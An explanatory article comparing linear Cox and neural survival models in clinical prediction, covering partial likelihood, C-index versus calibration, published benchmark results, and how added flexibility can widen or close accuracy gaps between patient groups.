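# Linear and neural survival models in medicine: accuracy, group disparities and fairness constraints

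## How linear and neural models predict a patient's risk

Survival models predict the time until an event such as death, relapse or admission to a nursing home. Medicine has relied for half a century on one family of them, the Cox proportional hazards models, the first of which the statistician David Cox published in 1972. The original model calculates a patient's risk score by adding up weighted characteristics such as age, blood pressure and tumour size. Newer versions use a neural network to calculate the score instead.

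These predictions help decide who gets scarce care. *Benchmarking Classical, Machine Learning, and Bayesian Survival Models for Clinical Prediction* (Gómez-Méndez, Phromsiri and colleagues, 2025) lists allocating intensive-care beds and planning discharges among their hospital uses. In October 2019 the Maryland Department of Health began ordering a waiting list for Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, by predicted time to nursing-home admission. *Equitable Allocation of Healthcare Resources with Fair Survival Models* (Keya, Islam and colleagues, 2021) describes first come, first served as the traditional rule for such lists.

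Suppose a hospital can replace its Cox score with a neural score that ranks patients slightly better on average across all patients. Every group may gain a little, or the group that supplied most of the training data may get all of the gain while the ranking of another group gets worse. To find out, the hospital has to measure the gap between groups under each model. It may then want to train either model with a fairness penalty, a term that discourages such gaps. First, it needs to know how the two models differ and what "better" means.

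### Survival data and the hazard

A survival dataset records each patient's characteristics x at the start, a length of time, and whether the event happened at the end of that time. Often the patient moves away, or the study ends while she is still alive, so the record gives only a minimum survival time. Statisticians call this censoring, and it can affect most of a dataset. Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite a 23-year study of prostate cancer in which about 68 to 80% of the men did not die of the disease and so count as censored.

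Excluding patients whose event has not yet been observed would bias the model. Chen (2024), in *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes*, gives the example of predicting when coma patients will wake. Those who have not yet woken may have highly abnormal brain activity, which makes waking unlikely. A model trained without them would be too optimistic about similar patients.

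Including patients who drop out of a study requires an assumption, usually that they have the same prospects as patients who stay and have the same recorded characteristics. For example, patients with high-grade tumours may leave a cancer study more often than others, which is not a problem as long as leaving is unrelated to survival within each grade. The assumption fails if people stop attending because they feel worse in a way that nobody recorded, and researchers generally cannot detect this from the observed data.

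The survival function S(t|x) is the probability that a patient with characteristics x has not had the event by time t. The hazard h(t|x) is the rate at which the event occurs at time t among patients with characteristics x who have not yet had it. A hazard of 0.02 per month means that about 2% of those patients will have the event in the next month. Adding up the hazard over time gives the cumulative hazard H, and the survival probability is exp(−H). A year at 0.02 per month gives H = 0.24 and a survival probability of about 0.79.

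### The Cox model and its partial likelihood

Linear and neural Cox models share one formula:

h(t|x) = h0(t) exp(f(x))

All patients share the same baseline hazard h0(t), which can vary over time in any way. The log-risk f(x) is a single number for each patient, and the patient's event rate is the baseline hazard multiplied by exp(f(x)), the relative hazard.

In the linear Cox model, f(x) is a weighted sum, b1x1 + b2x2 and so on, with one weight for each characteristic. A clinician can read the weights directly. If age in years has a weight of 0.05, each extra year multiplies the hazard by exp(0.05), or about 1.05, and ten years multiply it by about 1.65, regardless of the patient's other characteristics. In a neural Cox model, a network computes f(x). The standard example is *DeepSurv* (Katzman, Shaham and colleagues, 2018). The linear model is a special case of DeepSurv, because a network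 with a single linear layer and nothing nonlinear after it computes the same weighted sum, as Hu and Chen point out in *Fairness in Survival Analysis with Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024). DeepSurv's weights are harder to interpret, since the effect of one more year of age can depend on the patient's age and on everything else in the record.

Training works the same way for both models. At each event, the procedure takes all patients still under observation and computes the probability that the event would happen to the patient who had it. Suppose three patients are at risk, with log-risks of 1, 0 and −1, and the first one dies. Their relative hazards are 2.718, 1 and 0.368, which add up to 4.086, so the model gave the first patient a probability of 2.718/4.086, or about 0.67, of being the one to die at that moment. If the third patient had died instead, the probability would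 have been 0.09. The partial likelihood is the product of these probabilities over all observed events, and training adjusts the weights, or the network, to maximize it. A censored patient contributes no factor of her own, but she is included in the denominator for each event that occurs while she is under observation.

The baseline hazard cancels out of this calculation, as does any constant added to all three log-risks, so log-risks of 11, 10 and 9 would give the same 0.67. The partial likelihood therefore determines only patients' risks relative to one another. Chen notes that it can be read as a kind of ranking objective, since it improves when patients who die early have higher log-risks than those who outlive them.

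A second step converts relative hazards into actual probabilities, usually with a method that Norman Breslow proposed in 1972. At each event time, the cumulative baseline hazard increases by the number of deaths divided by the summed relative hazards of everyone at risk, which is 1/4.086, or 0.245, in the example. Multiplying this by each patient's relative hazard and converting the results to survival probabilities gives 0.51 for the first patient, 0.78 for the second and 0.91 for the third. A single death would change the curves far less in a cohort of thousands than it does with these three patients. If the first step is right but the second is wrong, the model will rank patients well but give inaccurate survival probabilities.

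### What a network adds and what it keeps

A plain weighted sum cannot represent curves or interactions between characteristics. If both very thin and very heavy patients are at high risk, a single weight for body-mass index is inadequate because it can only make predicted risk rise or fall across the whole range. An interaction means that the effect of one characteristic depends on another. Katzman and colleagues show that, without interactions, treatment in a Cox model shifts every patient's log-risk by the same amount, so the model favours the same treatment for everybody. Similarly, if smoking raises the risk of a heart attack more in women than in men, a single weight for smoking will fall between the two effects, closer to the effect for whichever sex had more events in the training data.

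How much accuracy the linear model loses depends on the true shape of the risk, as two simulations by Katzman and colleagues show. In each, they generated patients with ten characteristics, only two of which affected survival, then trained the models on 4,000 patients and tested them on 1,000. In the first, the true log-risk was a weighted sum, and the linear model and DeepSurv ranked the test patients about equally well, with a C-index (the share of comparable pairs in the right order) of 0.779 and 0.778. In the second, risk peaked at five times the baseline hazard for patients in the middle of the range on both relevant characteristics, and fell symmetrically in every direction. The linear model scored 0.487, no better than guessing, and DeepSurv scored 0.652. Because risk had no overall upward or downward trend along either characteristic, the best-fitting weighted sum gave every patient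 about the same risk.

This test favoured the network. Katzman and colleagues explain that they did not expect the linear model to perform well "without adding quadratic terms". An analyst who suspected a bump could add the squares of the two characteristics as extra inputs, which would let the Cox model fit a curve. Statisticians routinely add other terms too. A spline, for instance, replaces a single straight-line effect of age with several short curves that join smoothly. A product term, such as age times diabetes, lets the effect of age differ between people with and without diabetes. The log-risk is still a weighted sum, but it has more terms.

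Cox models range from a plain linear model to more flexible versions with splines and interaction terms, and DeepSurv is more flexible still. In a Cox model, the analyst has to choose which terms to include, and 14 characteristics give 91 possible pairs, not counting triples or curves. A network searches for these terms during training, though it needs enough data to tell a real interaction from noise. Researchers comparing Cox and neural models should therefore specify which Cox model they used, because a network may beat a plain weighted sum only by fitting a single curve in age that a spline would have caught.

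DeepSurv keeps the shared baseline. Linear and neural Cox models both assume that the ratio between two patients' hazards stays constant over time, which is called the proportional hazards assumption. Every survival curve is then the baseline curve raised to some power (in the three-patient example, 0.78 to the power 2.718 gives the first patient's 0.51), and two patients' curves can never cross. Real curves sometimes cross. For example, an operation may raise the risk of death in the first weeks and lower it for years afterwards, and no choice of f(x) can express that. Chen says the assumption often fails in real data, and *Deep Survival Machines* (2020) points out that neural Cox models still make it.

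Other networks drop the proportional-hazards assumption. DeepHit, by Lee, Zame and colleagues, divides time into intervals (months, in their experiments) and outputs a separate probability of the event for each. It has no common baseline or single log-risk, so a characteristic can matter a great deal early on and hardly at all later. Cox-Time, which Chen also describes, keeps the Cox formula but feeds time into the network along with the patient's characteristics. An analyst can also relax the assumption without a network, by adding the product of a characteristic and some function of time to an ordinary Cox model. DeepSurv keeps the assumption, even though it can model nonlinear relationships between characteristics and risk.

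### Ranking, squared error and calibration

The most common measure of a survival model's accuracy is the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that the model ranks correctly. Which pairs are comparable depends on censoring. Chen gives an example with three devices: A fails after 2 days, B fails after 10, and C is still running when its observation stops at day 6. A failed before both B and C, but whether B or C fails first is unknown, so that pair is excluded. A model that ranks A as riskier than B but safer than C gets one of the two remaining pairs right, for a C-index of 0.5. A Cox model ranks patients by log-risk alone, so the baseline hazard does not affect its C-index.

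The C-index does not measure how far apart two predictions are. In an example from *DeepCENT* (2022), one patient has the event and another does not, and predicted risks of 0.9 and 0.01 for them score no better than 0.8 and 0.05. The C-index also does not measure whether predicted probabilities are accurate. Lillelund and colleagues observe that a model could predict twice the true survival time for every patient without lowering its C-index.

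The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability of surviving to some date and the actual outcome, counted as 1 for survival and 0 for death, so lower is better. Patients censored before the date have no known outcome. The score makes up for them by giving extra weight to patients whose outcome is known. For example, if only half of patients remain uncensored at a given time, a patient whose outcome becomes known then counts double. These weights are accurate only if the estimated dropout rates are. If patients from poor districts leave the study more often, a single dropout curve for the whole cohort will give the wrong weights.

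Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed event rates. Lillelund and colleagues describe a model that gives each of 100 patients a 70% chance of surviving the year, when only 50 of them do. That model is badly calibrated, but it could still rank patients perfectly. Suppose a hospital follows 100 patients for five years, with none lost to follow-up, and 20 die. A model gives them five-year risks spread evenly from 50% down to 30%, with the highest risk for the patient who dies first, the next highest for the second, and so on. Its C-index is 1, but it predicts 40 deaths instead of 20, and its Brier score is 0.171, worse than the 0.160 the hospital would get by giving everyone a 20% risk. Halving all the predictions lowers the expected deaths to 20 and the Brier score to 0.145, while the C-index stays at 1.

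The effect of the halving depends on how the hospital uses the score. A waiting list uses only the order of the patients' scores, so nobody's place changes. But if the hospital treats everyone whose predicted risk is above 20%, it treats all 100 patients under the first set of predictions and 50 under the second.

The problem also occurs in published models. *The C-index illusion* (Da Silva and Alvares, 2026) re-examined a model of hard-drive failure with a reported C-index of 0.958. The observed risk of failure exceeded the average prediction by 1.2 percentage points at one year and 2.1 points at three. These errors are modest, but the near-perfect C-index would not have revealed them.

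A model that overstates risk for one group of patients and understates it for another may look well calibrated over the whole cohort, so a hospital that wants to know which patients benefit has to compute each of these measures separately for each group. Published studies seldom make this easy. Lillelund and colleagues reviewed 92 survival-analysis papers from 2023 to 2025 and found that about 72% used metrics that did not match their stated aims. Most relied on measures of ranking alone, so when a paper reports that a neural model is more accurate, it usually means that the model ranks patients better.

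## How much accuracy neural survival models gain over Cox models

On clinical tables with a few hundred patients, neural survival models usually rank patients no better than Cox models, and often worse. On large hospital databases with dozens of characteristics per patient, they have raised the C-index by 0.03 to 0.05. Most other published gains are between 0.01 and 0.03. A gain of 0.01 means the model correctly ranks one more of every hundred comparable pairs of patients.

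### A benchmark of 34 datasets

Burk, Zobolas and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Neutral Comparison Study of Survival Models on Low-Dimensional Data*, tested 19 models on 34 public datasets. They call the study neutral because they had no model of their own to promote. They also invited the maintainers of each method's software to comment on its settings. Every dataset had at least 100 observed events and fewer characteristics than patients, as is usual for a clinical risk score.

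The benchmark used nested cross-validation, which keeps the test patients out of every decision about the model. It split each dataset into three parts, trained on two and tested on the third, and rotated until each part had served as the test set. It split the training parts three ways again to choose the model's settings. For datasets with fewer than 500 events, it repeated the outer split ten times, which gave 30 test scores per model. The whole benchmark ran twice, with settings chosen once for the C-index and once for the integrated Brier score, which is the Brier score averaged over the follow-up period.

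No model did significantly better than Cox on either the C-index or the integrated Brier score. Four ranked slightly higher on the C-index, including the accelerated failure time model, a classical method that predicts survival time directly. Only two ranked higher on the integrated Brier score. Many of the flexible methods that performed about as well as Cox on the C-index did worse on the Brier score.

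This does not prove that the models are equally good. The significance test compared average ranks over 34 datasets and corrected for the number of models, so it could easily miss a small, consistent gain. Burk and colleagues also note that flexible methods can perform better on individual datasets.

A bigger limitation is that the benchmark left out DeepSurv and DeepHit. Both need intensive tuning, and without stable implementations Burk and colleagues could not run them reliably in early experiments. The benchmark is therefore only indirect evidence about neural networks, but random forests and boosted trees can also learn nonlinear effects and interactions. If ordinary clinical tables contained large effects of either kind, these methods should have outperformed Cox models.

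Kim, Lai and Zhang (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models Can Do Survival Analysis*, compared DeepSurv and DeepHit with the Cox model on 54 datasets with a median of 482 records. The Cox model had an average C-index of 0.695, DeepSurv 0.665 and DeepHit 0.622. DeepSurv also had a worse integrated Brier score than the Cox model, 0.172 against 0.158. Kim and colleagues think the networks probably did worse because they learn each dataset from scratch and the datasets were small. DeepHit's developers had used datasets of roughly 2,000 to 70,000 records.

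### Larger cohorts

Neural models appear to predict better than Cox models in national data. In *Predicting cardiovascular risk from national administrative databases using a combined survival analysis*, Barbieri, Mehta and colleagues (2021) followed 2,164,872 New Zealanders aged 30 to 74 for up to five years, during which 61,927 had a first cardiovascular event. They trained separate models for women and men, and their neural network maximized the Cox partial likelihood, as DeepSurv does. In women, the C-index was 0.813 for the network and 0.795 for the Cox model. In men, it was 0.771 for the network and 0.759 for the Cox model. The network improved the integrated Brier score by less than 1% in both sexes.

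However, the network used more information than the Cox model. The Cox model used age, ethnicity, deprivation, diabetes, atrial fibrillation and three types of preventive medicine, along with several interactions. The network used all of these plus the diagnoses, procedures and medicines on each person's record from the previous five years, in chronological order.

That history contained clues to risk factors that the databases do not record directly, such as smoking. A hospital code for current tobacco use roughly doubled a woman's predicted hazard, and a prescription for nicotine replacement raised it by 74%. The Cox model had no information on smoking among its inputs. Barbieri and colleagues could have added the tobacco code to it as another weighted input, but they did not, nor did they train a network on the Cox model's inputs alone. The gain of 0.018 in women therefore combines the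 effects of the network and the longer record, and the network's flexibility may account for only a small part of it.

Women who had received malathion, a treatment for head lice, also had a 37% higher predicted risk. Since head lice do not cause heart attacks, the prescription presumably reflects a person's household or circumstances. In calibration plots, the network's predictions also appeared closer than the Cox model's to the observed rates among Māori and among the most deprived fifth of the population, though Barbieri and colleagues judged this only by eye.

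*Personalized Treatment Recommendation System in Head and Neck Cancer Using Survival Analysis* (Fei, Liu and Balakrishnan, 2026) compared DeepSurv with a Cox model in a smaller study of 3,266 patients from Toronto. Both models used the same six characteristics: age, sex, smoking status, amount smoked, tumour stage and treatment. On the test patients, DeepSurv had a C-index of 0.695 and the Cox model 0.684. With only about 650 test patients, the 95% interval for the difference was wide, from −0.010 to 0.030, so DeepSurv could be slightly worse than Cox or noticeably better. Five-fold cross-validation, which tests on every patient once, gave a somewhat larger gap, 0.707 against 0.688.

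In the same study, adding tumour stage to a version of DeepSurv that lacked it raised the C-index from 0.654 to 0.688, three times the gain from replacing Cox with DeepSurv on the same test patients. Fei and colleagues had to leave out the tumour's HPV status because it was missing for almost half of the patients. Collecting it might have improved accuracy more than any change of model.

Teshale, Htun and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence improves risk prediction in cardiovascular disease*, report a larger gain in relatively healthy adults aged 70 or over. DeepSurv had a C-index of 0.662 and the Cox model 0.634, with integrated Brier scores of 0.046 and 0.048. Both C-indices are lower than those from New Zealand, probably in part because everyone in the cohort was old, so age did less to distinguish patients' risks. Teshale and colleagues also calculate that doctors would have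 to treat 9 or 10 people to prevent one event if they used the AI models, compared with 38 if they used the Cox model. This fourfold difference is surprising when the C-indices and Brier scores are so close. The number of people treated per event prevented depends heavily on the risk threshold for treatment, so it is a poor measure of how much more accurate a model is.

### When flexibility pays

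*Tabular Foundation Models for Clinical Survival Analysis via Survival-Aware Adaptation* (Pham, Cotugno and colleagues, 2026) compares Cox with DeepSurv on datasets of very different sizes. The table below gives six of the paper's nine results, with event counts calculated from the reported event rates. The last two datasets are intensive-care databases.

| Dataset | Patients | Events (approx.) | Characteristics | Cox C-index | DeepSurv C-index | Difference |
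|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans (lung cancer) | 137 | 130 | 8 | 0.697 | 0.657 | −0.040 |
| WHAS500 (heart attack) | 500 | 215 | 14 | 0.752 | 0.757 | +0.005 |
| METABRIC (breast cancer) | 1,904 | 1,100 | 9 | 0.614 | 0.638 | +0.024 |
| GBSG (breast cancer) | 2,232 | 1,270 | 7 | 0.643 | 0.670 | +0.027 |
| eICU | 66,719 | 4,700 | 97 | 0.754 | 0.784 | +0.030 |
| MIMIC-IV | 58,329 | 4,700 | 95 | 0.795 | 0.844 | +0.049 |

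DeepSurv also scored higher than Cox on the other three datasets, by 0.011 to 0.058. This seems to conflict with the averages from Kim and colleagues, where DeepSurv scored lower than Cox. However, half of their datasets had fewer than 500 records, while seven of the nine here had more than 1,900.

The number of events matters more than the number of patients, because only events add factors to the partial likelihood. MIMIC-IV covers more than 58,000 patients, but a model has only about 4,700 deaths to learn from. With only a few dozen deaths, a network with thousands of weights can fit them perfectly and still fail to predict deaths among new patients.

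Simulations give a rough idea of how much data flexible models need to outperform Cox. In *Balancing accuracy and Interpretability*, Shamsutdinova, Stamate and Stahl simulated patients with four characteristics, 20% of whom had the event, and compared Cox with DeepHit and a random forest. When the true risk included nonlinear effects or interactions, the two flexible models predicted better than Cox from about 500 patients, but they needed 1,000 to 5,000 to make full use of their flexibility. When the true log-risk was a weighted sum of the characteristics, Cox predicted better at every sample size, although its lead shrank as the data grew. Cox came close to its best performance with 200 to 500 patients.

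More characteristics also give a network more possible interactions and nonlinear effects to learn. The 95 characteristics in MIMIC-IV include vital signs, laboratory results and treatments from the first day in intensive care. They form 4,465 possible pairs, too many for an analyst to check by hand. For many of these measurements, such as body temperature and blood sodium, risk rises at both very high and very low values.

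Networks also have an advantage when the data are not in a table. The New Zealand network took each person's history as a sequence, including the number of months between entries. Someone would have to convert that history into columns, and decide in advance which details to keep, before a Cox model could use it. Scans and doctors' notes would need the same conversion. Giving each pixel in a scan a weight is pointless because a pixel in the same position can show different things in different patients, but a network can learn to recognize a tumour wherever it appears.

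This advantage largely disappears once measurements are extracted from the scans. Shamsutdinova and colleagues analysed two tabular datasets that included imaging data, one on Alzheimer's disease and one on head and neck cancer. Flexible models beat the Cox model on both, but the random forest did better than DeepHit each time. On three ordinary clinical datasets, covering diabetes, foot ulcers and heart attacks, neither the random forest nor DeepHit beat the Cox model.

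They also measured how much the flexible models contributed by blending their predictions with those of the Cox model and fitting the proportions to the data. In simulations with nonlinear effects or interactions, the flexible model made up more than 90% of the best blend. On the diabetes dataset, the random forest's share was 14%.

### Why a few good risk factors leave little to find

Many clinical scores use a short list of established risk factors. *Comparison of State-of-the-Art Neural Network Survival Models* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared neural models with the Pooled Cohort Equations, the American formulas for cardiovascular risk. Besides sex and race, these equations use seven factors: age, total cholesterol, HDL cholesterol, blood pressure, treatment for blood pressure, smoking and diabetes. Risk rises or falls steadily with each factor over most of its range, so a weighted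 sum represents their effects well. The seven factors form only 21 pairs, so an analyst can test every pair for an interaction.

Even where a curve exists, it may hardly affect the ranking. In the New Zealand network, each year of age raised risk by about 6% for people in their thirties, and by 11% for women and 13% for men in their sixties and seventies. If age were the only risk factor, replacing the 9% average with this curve would leave the C-index unchanged, because older people would still rank above younger ones.

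The curve changes the order of two people's predicted risks only when another factor offsets their age difference. Suppose smoking doubles the hazard. Smoking is then equivalent to about eight years of age if each year adds 9% to the hazard, and to about twelve if each year adds 6%. Among younger adults, switching from the average slope to the curve therefore reorders only pairs in which a smoker is between eight and twelve years younger than a non-smoker. The curve may still matter for calibration, since a model that uses the average slope at every age will give inaccurate risks at some ages.

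Using only seven numbers per person also limits how accurate any model can be. Two people with identical values will often have different outcomes because of their genes, their diet or chance. A more flexible model cannot predict these differences from the same seven numbers, but more information about each person might help.

DeepSurv gained 0.027 on GBSG even though the dataset has only seven characteristics. These include the number of affected lymph nodes and the levels of hormone receptors, whose effects tend to flatten out at high values. For example, going from no affected nodes to five matters much more than going from 20 to 25. An analyst could probably recover part of this gain in a Cox model by taking logarithms or adding splines, because a weighted sum works well only if the factors are on a suitable scale.

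### Weak baselines and selective publication

A network's apparent gain depends on how much effort went into the Cox model. The clearest example is the Alzheimer's table that Shamsutdinova and colleagues analysed, which has 55 characteristics for 285 people, of whom only 34 developed the disease. An ordinary Cox model has more weights than there are events in this table, so it fits mostly noise. Its C-index was 0.558, against 0.726 for DeepHit. A Cox model with a lasso penalty, which shrinks the weights and sets many of them to zero, reached 0.712, and DeepHit's remaining lead of 0.014 was not statistically significant. On the head and neck cancer table, the same penalty closed about half of the gap.

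Leaving curved effects out of the Cox model can exaggerate a gain in the same way. Barbieri and colleagues and Fei and colleagues both gave age a straight-line effect in their Cox models and did not test a spline, so nobody knows how much of either gain would remain with one. A hospital considering a neural model should first compare it with a Cox model that has splines for the main continuous characteristics and, if there are many characteristics, a penalty.

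The published record also looks too favourable to flexible models. *A Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence Models for Time-to-Event Outcome* (Teshale, Htun and colleagues, 2024) found 26 cardiovascular studies that compared machine learning or deep learning with a standard Cox model, and all 26 favoured the newer methods. If flexible models had a 90% chance of winning each comparison, they would win all 26 only about 6% of the time, and with an 80% chance, about 0.3% of the time. Burk and colleagues, who had no method of their own to promote, found that none of the 18 alternatives they tested was significantly better than Cox.

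Some of the 26 wins are probably real, since cardiovascular cohorts are often large, and 13 of the 33 studies in the review had at least 10,000 participants. But researchers who set out to build a network tend to tune it carefully and run Cox with default settings. Many also try several algorithms and emphasize the best one, which will sometimes beat Cox by luck. Studies that find a tie are also harder to publish. The review also counted penalized Cox models as machine learning, and they performed best in two of the 26 studies, even though they use a weighted sum just as ordinary Cox models do.

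### Survival foundation models in late 2026

The newest neural models, called tabular foundation models, are meant to work with small datasets. Developers first train the network on a very large number of tables, often artificial ones. A user then gives it a new table of patients with known outcomes, and it predicts the outcomes of other patients without further training. These models now often beat boosted trees in ordinary prediction tasks, but censoring makes survival data harder to model.

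Kim and colleagues adapted existing foundation models by turning survival into a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has died by each of several dates. Their best version had an average C-index of 0.699 over the 54 datasets, 0.034 above DeepSurv but only 0.004 above Cox. Its integrated Brier score was also better, at 0.152 compared with 0.158 for Cox and 0.172 for DeepSurv.

Pham and colleagues attached a small survival model to a foundation model and trained only the survival model on the patients. Their best versions scored 0.856 on MIMIC-IV and 0.797 on eICU, which is 0.061 and 0.043 above Cox but only 0.012 and 0.013 above DeepSurv. DeepSurv, an ordinary neural Cox model, had therefore already achieved most of the gain on these large databases.

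The strongest result on small datasets comes from *SurvICL* (Alberge, Bleistein et al., October 2026). *SurvICL* trains its model on artificial patients whose true event times are known. The model receives censored records, but its predictions are scored against the true times, so it learns to allow for censoring. In the artificial data, differences in risk between patients can also fade over time, which the proportional hazards assumption rules out.

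They then tested SurvICL and 20 other methods on 63 datasets that they had not used for any design decisions. On the integrated Brier score, SurvICL won 82.9% of its comparisons with the other methods. Cox came second with 71.3%, ahead of DeepSurv, the other deep networks and all the earlier survival foundation models they tested. SurvICL's lead over Cox was statistically significant. On the C-index, SurvICL won 77.7% of its comparisons, and random survival forests came second with 71.6%.

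Beating Cox by 0.001 counts as much toward a win rate as beating it by 0.1. DeepSurv's scores were also lowered by three small datasets on which its training failed, because Alberge and colleagues assigned it a very poor score for each. On datasets with fewer than 1,000 records, SurvICL ranked above Cox on the Brier score and level with it on the C-index, but the differences were not significant. Cox was also slightly better calibrated across the 63 datasets.

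Some caution is reasonable because SurvICL's developers ran the test themselves. Kim and colleagues' method performed slightly better than Cox in their own experiments, but worse than Cox in those of Alberge and colleagues, who used a different mix of datasets. SurvICL could likewise do worse when others test it, although holding out 63 datasets makes this less likely.

On datasets with more than 1,000 records, SurvivalBoost, a form of boosted trees, did best on the Brier score, with a win rate of 86.9%. A hospital with thousands of patients should therefore test boosted trees as well as networks. One with a few hundred can expect SurvICL to do about as well as a penalized Cox model, perhaps a little better, but it would give up the Cox model's weights, which a clinician can read.

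## Why a more flexible model can help one group and harm another

Replacing a Cox model with a neural network may improve predictions for most of a hospital's patients but worsen them for a smaller group. It can also help the smaller group most. The effect on each group depends on why the Cox model's predictions for that group were wrong.

### Noise, bias and variance

In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) trace each group's errors to three sources. Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make from the recorded characteristics, because patients with identical records often have different outcomes. Bias is error from a model that cannot fit the true relationship, such as a weighted sum when both very thin and very heavy patients are at high risk. Variance is error from having too few patients. If the hospital retrained its model on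 another sample from the same population, the predictions would change, and smaller samples would produce larger changes.

For squared error, the parts add up within each group:

error = noise + squared bias + variance

The gap in expected squared error between two groups is the sum of their differences in noise, squared bias and variance. The Brier score at a fixed date is a squared error, so it splits this way. The C-index doesn't, because it compares pairs of patients, but a model that fits one group badly will often rank the patients in that group badly too.

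Measuring more characteristics reduces noise, a more flexible model reduces bias, and recruiting more patients reduces variance. Noise is the same for every model that uses the same characteristics, so when a hospital switches from a linear model to a flexible one, a group's error can change only through bias and variance, which tend to move in opposite directions. *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Survival Analysis Problems* (2011) notes that the lower an algorithm's bias, the more its predictions depend on the training sample, especially if the sample is small or has many characteristics.

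Differences in noise between groups limit what any training method can achieve. Suppose doctors record the important risk factors more carefully for men than for women. Chen and colleagues prove that no model can then have equal errors for both groups unless it gets more information or has more bias or variance than the best possible model. In practice, a developer who requires equal errors but doesn't collect better data on women has to make the predictions for men worse.

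### When the smaller group has too few patients

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients from a majority group and 1,000 from a minority group. It trains separate models for each group: a linear model with 10 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and a flexible model with 100. The linear model has a squared bias of 0.02 in both groups because the true risk is slightly curved, and the flexible model has no bias. Suppose also that a model's variance is its number of parameters divided by the number of patients in the group, which is roughly right for ordinary linear regression with a noise variance of 1.

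Excluding noise, which neither model can change, the linear model's error is 0.02 + 10/10,000 = 0.021 in the majority and 0.02 + 10/1,000 = 0.030 in the minority. The flexible model's error is 100/10,000 = 0.010 in the majority and 100/1,000 = 0.100 in the minority. Flexibility halves the majority's error but more than triples the minority's. Averaged over all 11,000 patients, the error falls from 0.0218 to 0.0182, so a hospital that looks only at overall accuracy will choose the flexible model, but the gap between the groups grows tenfold, from 0.009 to 0.090.

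The overall error does not depend on how small the minority is. Halving a group doubles its variance but also halves its weight in the average, so the two effects cancel. The flexible model's overall error would still be 0.0182 if each group had 5,500 patients, or if the minority had only 500 and an error of 0.200.

The flexible model does better in a group of n patients if the variance it adds, 90/n, is smaller than the squared bias it removes, 0.02. That takes more than 4,500 patients, or roughly 4,500 events for a Cox model. At the death rate of about 8% in MIMIC-IV, 4,500 deaths would require about 56,000 patients from that group alone. Real networks need fewer patients because developers penalize large weights and stop training early, which keeps a network from using all its parameters freely. Some groups are still far too small, such as the Black men in the study by Deng and colleagues.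 A fairness constraint can also overfit when a group has so few patients.

### When the linear model suits only the majority

Now suppose the hospital trains a single model on all 11,000 patients. The linear form fits the majority perfectly, but risk follows a different pattern in the minority. For example, a blood marker might raise risk steadily in the majority but only above a threshold in the minority. The linear model therefore has a squared bias of 0.20 in the minority. Its variance is 10/11,000 (about 0.001), and the flexible model's is 100/11,000 (about 0.009). The table shows both examples.

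| Training | Model | Majority error | Minority error | Overall error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | Linear | 0.021 | 0.030 | 0.0218 | 0.009 |
| Separate models | Flexible | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.0182 | 0.090 |
| One model | Linear | 0.001 | 0.201 | 0.0191 | 0.200 |
| One model | Flexible | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.0091 | 0 |

This time the flexible model removes the gap but slightly raises the majority's error. The example favors the flexible model because it assumes that both groups help to estimate every parameter. In reality, a network must learn any pattern specific to the minority from minority patients alone. If it had to use 50 parameters for each group, the errors would be 0.005 for the majority and 0.050 for the minority. The gap of 0.045 would still be less than a quarter of the linear model's.

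Overall accuracy improves in both examples, so a hospital cannot use it to tell which situation applies. Chen and colleagues suggest training the model on samples of increasing size and plotting each group's error. They fit a curve of the form αn^(−β) + δ, where n is the sample size and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. More patients will help if a group's error is still falling steeply, but if the curve has flattened out, the remaining error is noise or bias.

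One test used US census records and a random forest that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The model missed a larger share of the high earners among women than among men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut this difference by 40%, and the trend suggested that a difference of about 0.04 would remain with unlimited data. An analyst who had imposed a fairness constraint at 1,000 people would have given up accuracy to close a gap that more data would have narrowed.

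Group size was a poor guide to error in their other main test, which predicted hospital deaths from the clinical notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients. The model, a logistic regression, was most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up only 3.4% of the sample, compared with 71% for White patients. Black and Hispanic patients died at similar rates (10.9% and 10.3%), yet the model's error rates for them differed widely. Such differences may come from noise, which depends on how well the notes capture each group's condition.

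Chen and colleagues also found that training separate models raised the errors of both groups, because each model had fewer people to learn from. But in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) show mathematically that, in a simplified neural network, one shared model can have a wider gap between groups than separate models would, even when the groups are the same size. Stopping training early or choosing the right penalty on large weights can reduce this effect, but some gaps remain however many parameters the model has. Their network has no nonlinear steps, so it is only a rough guide to how DeepSurv would behave.

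### Model size and the worst-served group

Researchers have tested flexibility more directly by making image and text classifiers larger and recording the highest error in any group. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Few of the blond people were men, so a network could get most answers right by using gender as a shortcut, which researchers call a spurious correlation. To discourage this, Sagawa and colleagues gave small groups extra weight, so that each of the four combinations of hair colour and gender counted equally in training.

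The smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. As the networks grew, their average error fell, but their worst-group error rose above 60%. The large networks did worst on blond men, even though they labelled every blond man in the training data correctly. A second dataset contained photographs of birds, with the background as the shortcut. On this dataset, the worst-group error was 26.6% for a small model and at least 42.4% for models large enough to fit the training data perfectly.

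One explanation is that large networks memorize the exceptions to a shortcut, a feature that usually but not always predicts the outcome. Suppose that out of 3,000 training examples, the shortcut is wrong for 300 and the real signal, which is noisy, is wrong for 600. A large network has to memorize whichever examples its chosen signal gets wrong. Training tends to settle on the solution that needs less memorizing, which here is the shortcut. A small network cannot memorize the 300 exceptions, and because training gives them extra weight, it does better by learning the real signal.

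In simulations, larger models harmed the worst group only when the majority was large and the shortcut was informative enough compared with the real signal. When the groups were equal in size, larger models helped. Discarding examples from the larger groups until all four groups were the same size also reversed the effect. A large network trained on 3.4% of the celebrity photographs had a worst-group error of 15.1%. Its average error was 11.1%, about the same as the 11.3% of the small network trained on all of them. Giving some examples extra weight stops mattering once a network fits every example perfectly, whereas discarding examples reduces how much the network must memorize to use the real signal.

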